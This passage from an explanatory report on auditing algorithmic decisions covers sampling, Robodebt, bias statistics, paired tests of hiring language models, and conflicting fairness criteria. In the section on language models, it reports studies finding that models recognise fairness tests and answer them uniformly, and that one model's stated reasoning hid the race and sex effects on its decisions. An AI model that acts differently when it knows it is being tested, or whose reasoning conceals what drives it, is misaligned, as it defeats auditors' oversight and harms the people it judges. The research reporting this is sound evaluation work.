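It also assumes that the sample is random. Complaints can reveal what kinds of fault exist, but they come from people who suspected a mistake and knew where to write. The woman whose CV lost an employer could not have seen that from her rejection email. The auditor should draw the sample from a full list of decisions, including those in the applicant's favour.

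Even a random sample can miss a fault concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose a tenth of applicants send two-column CVs and the converter drops an employer from 4% of those. The fault then affects 0.4% of all applications, and a random sample of 299 applications has about a 30% chance of missing it. If the auditor suspects two-column CVs, a separate random sample of 74 of them has a 95% chance of including the fault.

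Finding an error is easier than measuring how common such errors are. If an auditor finds three wrong decisions in a sample of 299, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. An employer deciding whether to reopen one year's rejections may want a larger sample than an auditor who only needs to show that the fault exists.

### Robodebt: a correct calculation of the wrong thing

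Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It compared the income people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match and the person supplied no further evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, even though entitlement to benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

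A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, then lose her job and earn nothing for the 13 fortnights to the end of June. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives an income of A$1,000 every fortnight.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. She claims only after losing her job, reports no income and correctly receives A$500 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in all. The system treats her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight during that time, which would have entitled her to nothing, so it calculates that she owes the whole A$6,500 when she owes nothing. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that may be years old.

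An auditor can find the error only by comparing the result with the law and the payslips. Repeating the calculation would not reveal it, because the tax record is accurate, A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, and the software did what its designers intended. In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

Comparing groups may also miss the error, just as equal selection rates could hide the converter fault. If the system examines 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and 2,000 people in each group have irregular earnings and receive a false debt, the rate is 20% for both. A comparison by sex would show no difference, even though 4,000 people would receive demands for money they do not owe. Comparing people with steady and irregular earnings would reveal a gap, but someone would first have to suspect that this difference mattered.

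If instead more women than men had irregular earnings, the comparison would show a gap. But it might lead to the wrong fix, because the government could close the gap by sending more false debts to men.

Checking random cases would have worked much better here. If one in five people examined receives a false debt, an auditor who checks 14 random cases against payslips has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false debt.

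### What public auditors have found

Public audit offices, which check government spending and administration, have begun to examine government algorithms, but mostly by looking at how agencies control their systems. The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit developed a set in 2021 and applied it to nine government algorithms. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) names the three that passed: one that matched traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers, one that checked benefit payments, and one that decided whether people were medically fit to drive.

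The failures ranged from bias to basic security. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when incidents were likely. The National Office for Identity Data could not verify for itself that its outsourced algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

The driving-fitness system passed even though it made some decisions automatically, so an organisation can automate a serious decision and keep it under control. The Court of Audit also warned against assuming that switching a system off is safe. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

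In October 2024, the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to Dutch News's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the dangers of about half, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms.

In 2026 the Dutch audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, published *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, an audit of the justice ministry that covers a police algorithm called iTrechter. Cameras on main roads read the number plate of every passing vehicle, iTrechter flags patterns that may indicate crime, and officers decide which cars to check. The auditors tested 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor approves each profile (the pattern that iTrechter looks for) before use, and no profile may run for more than a year.

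However, for the motorway team that the auditors studied, the police do not record what the flags lead to, so nobody can say how many flags officers follow up or how many of those produce a result. A decision auditor would need these records to test the officers' part in the decision and to estimate how many drivers they stop for no good reason. The police had also not carried out a legally required data protection impact assessment. In answers to parliament, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the auditors added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, and that about half the profiles examined lacked an explicit justification for the personal data they used.

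New York's public auditors could not even get a full list of the systems. In 2023 State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli reported that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). His office published a follow-up report on 27 August 2026, separate from its audit of how the city enforces its hiring law. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of the three earlier recommendations, and had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

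New York City still has no complete inventory of its AI tools and relies on agencies to report their own, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Some risk assessments are voluntary, and the public has no formal process for raising concerns. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools, which is progress but doesn't show that the inventory is complete. Self-reporting has also produced few disclosures at the state level, where only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public, according to Zou's *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (2026).

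These gaps make individual decisions harder to check. An auditor cannot draw a random sample of decisions from a system that no one has listed, and without a complaints process, the auditor may have no case to reconstruct. City law now requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools and set up a public complaints process. The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. By late August, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced no further plans.

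## How analysts detect bias

A bias detection analyst has to establish whether groups get different results from a system, whether chance could explain the difference, and what causes it. Each question needs its own evidence, because an analyst can be almost certain that a tool advances women less often than men without knowing why.

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply in a later hiring round, and the scoring tool advances 300 of the men and 180 of the women to interview. The selection rates are 30% for men and 22.5% for women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an *impact ratio* of 0.75.

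### The four-fifths rule and the role of chance

American employers have long compared this ratio with 0.8. The threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, a disproportionately bad effect on a group (EEOC, 2024). The scoring tool's ratio is below 0.8, and advancing 12 more women would have raised it to exactly 0.8.

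The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, analysts often use a two-proportion test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if the tool advanced men and women at the same underlying rate. Here the tool advanced 480 of 1,800 applicants, or 26.7%, so the calculation is:

z = (0.300 − 0.225) ÷ √[0.267 × 0.733 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)] ≈ 3.6

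By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Chance produces a z of 3.6 or more about once in 3,000 times. With a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would be the same but the evidence would be much weaker.

| | All applicants | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
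| Men advanced | 300 of 1,000 | 30 of 100 |
| Women advanced | 180 of 800 | 18 of 80 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Probability of a gap at least this large by chance | 0.04% | 26% |
| 95% interval for the true ratio | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.45 to 1.24 |

In the smaller sample, two more successful women would have taken the tool past the four-fifths line. The result is not significant, but that doesn't show the tool is fair, because the data are about as consistent with a tool that advances women at less than half the men's rate as with one that favours women. With the larger sample, the analyst can be confident that the tool advances women less often than men, but the interval includes 0.8, so the true ratio may be on either side of the legal line.

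With very large numbers, the two checks can disagree the other way. If a tool advances 30% of 100,000 men and 29% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.97 and z is 4.9. The tool easily passes the four-fifths rule, but 1,000 more women would have been interviewed at the men's rate. Under the guidelines, agencies may count a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and may disregard a larger one based on small numbers. *Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC's guidance on hiring software, called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on it or on statistical significance.

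The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts the people a tool advances or the people it rejects. A tool that advances 98% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.92, but it rejects women five times as often as men. Results can also differ between one stage and the whole hiring process. When the whole process shows no adverse impact, agencies following the guidelines don't usually expect an employer to examine each part. Recruiters who favour women at interview could therefore hide the effect of a tool that disadvantages women earlier. An analyst checking the tool should measure its results before anyone else changes them.

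The rule's legal standing in the United States is now doubtful. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards hiring by race. The department still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the guidelines from its rules. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that the guidelines would be withdrawn in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The withdrawal would not bind other agencies.

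*Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) quotes experts who told employers to keep analysing adverse impact despite the shift. The calculation is as useful as before, but analysts writing for American employers should no longer present a ratio of 0.8 as a settled legal threshold.

### Small and overlapping groups

A tool can advance men and women at the same rate, and Black and White applicants at the same rate, while disadvantaging people of a particular sex and race. Suppose it advances 20 of 100 White men, 40 of 100 White women, 40 of 100 Black men and 20 of 100 Black women. It advances 30% of each sex and 30% of each race, but Black women advance at half the rate of Black men. Analysts can find this only by comparing the smaller groups defined by both sex and race.

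Suppose the 800 women include 40 Asian women, and that in the long run the tool would advance 30% of them, the same as men. The tool still has about a 20% chance of advancing nine or fewer in this round, which would break the four-fifths rule. If the analyst checks ten groups of 40, all with the same 30% long-run rate, the tool has about an 89% chance of breaking the rule for at least one of them.

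Significance tests produce fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. If the tool advances only six of the 40 Asian women, half the men's rate, z is about 2.0, barely above the usual threshold. An analyst who makes ten comparisons should also require stronger evidence for each one. A common correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which for ten raises the threshold to about 2.8. The analyst would then report no significant difference, even though the women may be getting half as many interviews as they should.

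More data is the best remedy. The guidelines let agencies consider results from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. For an AI tool, this works only if the vendor hasn't changed the model in the meantime. If there is no more data, the analyst can at least report the number of applicants and the confidence interval for every group, so readers don't take "not significant" to mean "no difference".

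### When nobody has recorded race or sex

For all of these calculations, the analyst needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. The simplest way to find out is to ask applicants and hide their answers from recruiters and the tool. Some people will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. Suppose 600 of the 800 women state their sex and the tool advances 120 of them, or 20%, while it advances 60 of the 200 who decline, or 30%. If the men who answer are typical of all the men, the analyst gets a ratio of 0.67 instead of 0.75. Asking before applicants learn the outcome keeps a rejection from influencing who replies.

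An analyst who doesn't have data on applicants' sex or race has to estimate it. A first name is often a good guide to sex. For race, American analysts can combine surname and address in a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. They start with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each race based on where the applicant lives.

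To keep the example simple, suppose everyone is either Black or White. Of the people with an applicant's surname, 40% are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black people and 1 in every 10,000 of its White people. The probability that she is Black is:

(0.40 × 3) ÷ (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1) = 1.2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.67

Adding her address raises the estimated probability that she is Black from 40% to 67%. The calculation assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in the neighbourhood whatever their surname. An analyst who labels everyone with her surname in that neighbourhood as Black will mislabel about one in three.

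Such mistakes can hide a real difference. Suppose the tool advances 300 of 1,000 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67, and the analyst mislabels a random 20% of each group. The people labelled Black are then 400 Black and 200 White applicants, of whom the tool advanced 140, or 23.3%. Among those labelled White, it advanced 260 of 900, or 28.9%. The measured ratio is 0.81, so a tool that breaks the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

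Mistakes that aren't random can exaggerate the difference instead. Suppose the tool favours applicants from richer areas, where the method is more likely to label Black people as White. If the tool advanced 35 of the 100 Black applicants labelled White and 30 of the 200 White applicants labelled Black, the measured ratio would be 0.47.

If an applicant's surname and neighbourhood suggest a two-thirds chance of being Black and a one-third chance of being White, analysts can count the applicant in those proportions instead of assigning a single race. This uses more of the information, but it gives Black and White applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood the same estimated selection rate, so it misses any difference between them. A better safeguard is to ask a random sample of applicants for their race and compare their answers with the estimates.

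The law also limits what analysts may collect. EU law treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive personal data, along with health and political opinions. Amendments to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, created a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions in the new Article 4a for providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment tools:

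- the use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits must restrict re-use, and security must be state of the art;
- the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

The article extends the permission beyond high-risk systems and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. When the article was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" test. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that many of the duties for high-risk systems have moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For now, the Act permits the vendor of the scoring tool to use applicants' race to check for bias, but the high-risk duties that would require the vendor to check for bias do not yet apply.

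American policy has moved the other way. The 1978 guidelines call for employers to keep records by sex and race, and since 1966 large companies have also had to report the make-up of their workforce every year. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end those reports, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not have supplied the scoring tool's selection rates, but they helped investigators decide which employers to look at first. The agency's chair argues that companies misused the figures to hire by race and sex, and that the agency can still subpoena data for an investigation.

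### Looking for the cause

A significant gap between men and women can arise without the tool treating anyone differently because of their sex. Suppose the 1,800 applicants wanted two kinds of job:

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 240 of 600 | 96 of 240 | 40% for both |
| Marketing | 60 of 400 | 84 of 560 | 15% for both |
| Total | 300 of 1,000 | 180 of 800 | 30% for men, 22.5% for women |

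Within each job, the tool advances men and women at the same rate. The overall gap exists because most women applied for marketing, where few applicants of either sex scored 70 or higher. The employer might still ask why the tool scores marketing applicants so low, but changing how it handles women's names would not close the gap.

Comparing only similar candidates can also hide bias. Suppose the CV converter drops employers more often from women's files, and the analyst compares only men and women with the same recorded years of experience. Because the missing employers shorten the women's records, the analyst ends up comparing women with less experienced men, and the tool looks fair. Analysts should therefore be wary of adjusting for anything the system may have got wrong.

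The cause of a gap now matters more in American disputes. In the Justice Department's view, anyone who claims that a hiring practice has an unlawful effect must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than an outside factor or another step in hiring. An analyst can sometimes test this with the kind of rerun a decision auditor uses on a single file. If restoring the lost employers raises the women's selection rate from 22.5% to 28%, the converter accounts for most of the gap.

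### Paired testing

The name-swap test is a kind of *paired test*, in which two applications differ only in a signal of group membership. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes an experiment, published in 2004, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment at 108 large American companies found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

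Because the two applications in a pair are otherwise identical, only the pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of a gap. Suppose an analyst submits 1,000 CVs to the scoring tool, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The tool advances both versions of 260 CVs and rejects both versions of 700. It advances only the man's version of 30 and only the woman's version of 10. *McNemar's test* compares the 30 with the 10:

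(|30 − 10| − 1)² ÷ (30 + 10) ≈ 9.0

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so this result is strong evidence that the name matters. An analyst who ignored the pairing would compare 290 successes in 1,000 with 270 in 1,000, get a z-score of 1.0 and conclude that chance could explain the difference.

The test measures the effect of the changed signal but not of other differences between real applicants. If women send two-column CVs more often than men, the converter will disadvantage them, but the test won't detect this because the converter drops the same employer from both versions of a CV. The tool could pass every name-swap test and still advance women at 22.5%, so analysts also need the selection rates from real applications.

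### Paired tests of language models

Many hiring tools now contain a large language model, which makes it practical to run paired tests tens of thousands of times. In an early study, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can match résumés to jobs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases. Later models give different results, and some of the gaps have reversed.

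Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job advertisements, with four pairs of candidates for each. They had each model act as a hiring manager, gave it one candidate at a time, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the human employers did in the later experiment. None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results would not remain significant after a correction for testing 14 models. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

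Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage caused the reversal, but they did not test that explanation. They also included only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about a whole generation. Still, the results give employers good reason to look for bias in both directions.

The text around a résumé in a prompt can affect bias as much as the choice of model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real résumés with different names, and the models were told not to discriminate. In a simple set-up, the four open models showed gaps in interview rates of less than 2%. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black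 candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when the employer was Meta. Across the experiments, interview rates differed by up to 12%, and the gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

The commercial models' racial gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked them to reason before answering, but returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description, which the researchers suspected were responsible, made little difference. Reading Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which the model changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. An analyst therefore has to test the tool with the employer's own instructions and job details. Even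 these experiments were only partly realistic, because they usually left out detailed job descriptions.

A test of more recent models found less evidence of bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings of applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Black job applicants were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a small difference that is not clearly distinguishable from chance.

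A null result is useful only if the test could have found a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. Their analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. Their method can therefore reliably detect large disparities, but not ones as small as those in dispute. With 12,000 more entries for the hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. They could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

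They also found that models recognise when they are being tested. Shown one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and 89% of the time described such a comparison as a test for fairness or bias. Such ties do not show how a model ranks real candidates, so the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. In those rankings, a candidate's place in the list had an effect at least as large as any demographic difference they measured. One of their side tests first suggested a gap of 0.32 rating points against Black applicants, but the two groups had received different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 once the researchers accounted for this.

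The choice of signal can change the result too. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. But the male versions also described the candidate in stereotypically male terms, for example as a "technical lead" where the female version used "people manager".

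To separate the effect of wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues varied them independently in 300 résumés. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations tested, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Changing everything at once would have made differences that came largely from the wording look like effects of the applicant's sex. The wording still matters to real applicants if men and women tend to describe themselves differently.

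According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues also found, using 14.8 million prompts, that signalling the same group in different ways could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. An analyst should therefore use several signals and many names for each group, and report the results separately before averaging them. Testing each output the employer uses is also worthwhile, because a model that favours women for interviews could still suggest lower salaries for them.

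### Whether naming companies led them to reduce errors

Most of these researchers name the models they test. Two older studies of facial analysis software looked at whether companies respond to being named. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. To get enough faces of each sex with darker and lighter skin, they assembled 1,270 photographs of politicians from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

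In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three products covered in *Gender Shades* on the same photographs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier study had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

The three named companies clearly improved, and the timing suggests that publicity helped. However, they knew what kind of test to expect, so their products may have improved less on other photographs. The first round did not include Amazon's or Kairos's products, so it is impossible to know whether those products were also improving, or how much of the other companies' progress came from being named.

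## What a fairness auditor judges, and why fairness measures conflict

A measured difference becomes a finding only when someone compares it with a criterion. For example, the gap between the scoring tool's selection rates for men and women can violate one criterion and meet another.

The fairness auditor therefore has to state which criterion applies, who chose it and why. Sometimes a law or contract specifies the criterion. If the organization being audited chooses it, the auditor needs to check its reasons, because a vendor that already has the results can often find a measure that makes its product look fair. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, so calculation alone can't justify the choice of criterion.

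### What each criterion requires

Most fairness criteria compare a system's predictions with what turned out to be true. For a tool that flags benefit claims for investigation, a *false positive* is a sound claim that it flags, and a *false negative* is a faulty claim that it misses. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound claims that the tool flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of faulty claims that it misses.

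| Criterion | What it requires | Whom it protects when a flag means an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The tool flags the same share of each group | Groups that would otherwise face more investigations, whatever the reason |
| Equal false positive rates | Among people with sound claims, it flags the same share of each group | People who did nothing wrong |
| Equal false negative rates | Among people with faulty claims, it misses the same share of each group | People whose mistakes it would otherwise catch more often than other groups' mistakes |
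| Equal precision | Among people it flags, the same share of each group has a faulty claim | People under suspicion, for whom a flag should be equally good evidence |
| Calibration | People with the same score are equally likely to have a faulty claim, whatever their group | Anyone whose case an official judges by the score |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar results | A person who fares worse than someone in the same position |

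When a flag benefits the person flagged, different people are at risk. If the scoring tool flags applicants worth interviewing, the people harmed are the qualified applicants it misses, and equal false negative rates protect them. Equal false positive rates would only give unqualified men and women the same chance of an undeserved interview.

Calibration and equal precision are easy to confuse, but a calibrated tool can be more precise for one group than for another. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of claims with a score of 6 and 80% of claims with a score of 8 are faulty, so the scores are calibrated. The tool flags 400 claims from each group. If 300 of group A's flagged claims have a score of 8 and 100 have a score of 6, the precision for group A is 75%. If 100 of group B's have a score of 8 and 300 have a score of 6, the precision for group B is 65%.

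Individual fairness is the only criterion in the table that doesn't compare groups. To apply it, the auditor has to decide which people count as similar. That is easy in a name-swap test but hard when one applicant has ten years' experience and the other has seven years and a better degree. A tool can meet every group criterion while treating two nearly identical people differently. It can also satisfy individual fairness by applying the same bad rule to all similar people.

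### Why the criteria conflict

A tool can rarely have both equal precision and equal error rates across groups, though each seems to mean that it works equally well for everyone. The two conflict because groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of a group that actually has the property the tool is meant to detect.

Suppose a group makes *N* claims and a share *p* of them is faulty. The tool catches all but the false negatives, so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV (positive predictive value, another name for precision) is the share of flags that are correct, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* sound claims gives the false positive rate, FPR, in an equation that Chouldechova uses to prove the conflict:

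FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the base rate, *p*, can differ on the right-hand side. The group with the higher base rate must therefore have the higher false positive rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty claims (base rate) | 1,500 (50%) | 900 (30%) |
| Faulty claims flagged | 1,050 | 630 |
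| Sound claims flagged | 700 | 420 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 700 of 1,500 (47%) | 420 of 2,100 (20%) |

A person with a sound claim is more than twice as likely to face an investigation in group A as in group B. If closing that gap lowers group A's false positive rate to 20% and precision stays at 60%, the tool will miss 70% of group A's faulty claims but only 30% of group B's. If both groups instead have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, precision will be 78% for group A and 60% for group B, so a flag will be weaker evidence against people in group B. Equalizing selection rates would require errors, since an error-free tool would flag 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

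There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the equation allows everything else to be equal too, but doesn't guarantee it. If the tool predicts perfectly, it makes no errors in either group. For this equation, it is enough that the tool never flags a sound claim, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions:

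- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- people who have the property get the same average score in both groups;
- people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it would still apply if a committee replaced the software.

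However, a vendor cannot use these results to excuse every gap, however large. Chouldechova calculates that allowing even a small difference in precision between groups, for example by giving each group its own cut-off, makes a wide range of error rates possible. A more accurate tool can also narrow several gaps at once. The auditor should ask how large each gap is and what the vendor did to try to reduce it.

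### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Its journalists used the records of people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, following each person for two years. They counted a score above 4 as high risk.

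Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have been labelled high risk. Chouldechova reanalysed the data for 6,150 defendants, and her results imply false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as White defendants to have been labelled low risk.

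Northpointe replied that the scores had equal precision, because Black and White defendants labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova found that both sides' figures were right. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had equal precision at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but its error rates were unequal across cut-offs.

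The recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for White defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

In Northpointe's favour, a judge needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that otherwise the judge has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their race. In ProPublica's favour, a defendant who would not have reoffended gains nothing from the high-risk label being equally reliable for both races. If defendants labelled high risk served a year longer than the rest, the gap in false positive rates would mean that, among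 people who would not reoffend, Black defendants served about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants.

Differences in criminal history explain only part of this. Before any adjustment, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black people. After Chouldechova accounted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

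An auditor could not have settled the dispute by checking the arithmetic. For bail or sentencing, there is a good case for giving false positive rates more weight, because people who would not have reoffended lose their liberty through these errors. The case is weaker if officials use the score to decide who gets help, as they do with some risk scores.

Both sides also relied on records of who was caught, which is not the same as who committed a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 30%, although the true rates are equal. A reoffender whom the tool correctly flags but the police never catch counts as a false positive in the records, and this happens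 more often in group B.

This objection weakens both ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's precision figures. Auditors of hiring tools have a similar problem, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Managers' ratings of the people it hired may also be biased. An auditor who reports error rates should say where the "true" outcomes came from and how much the result would change if those outcomes were wrong in a plausible way.

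### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. The city gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports several versions of the model and ran tests for them on the real data. Lighthouse Reports published the results in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not sex or nationality. It flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. Staff then checked each flagged application, and investigators could request bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so a false positive could be distressing even if the person eventually received the benefit.

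The city chose to equalise the number of people flagged wrongly as a share of everyone in their group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered equal precision but thought that measure was too concerned with the efficiency of the predictions. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model show how much the choice mattered:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
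|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the fourth. Of the first three, the city's measure shows the smallest relative gap. By these figures, 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones merited investigation, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was blameless and could be wrongly flagged. Even if the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure on its measure to 13.7%, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. Someone who cares most about innocent people would therefore have reason to prefer the false positive rate.

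The city first tried the model on past applications, without affecting the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of the MIT Technology Review article. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

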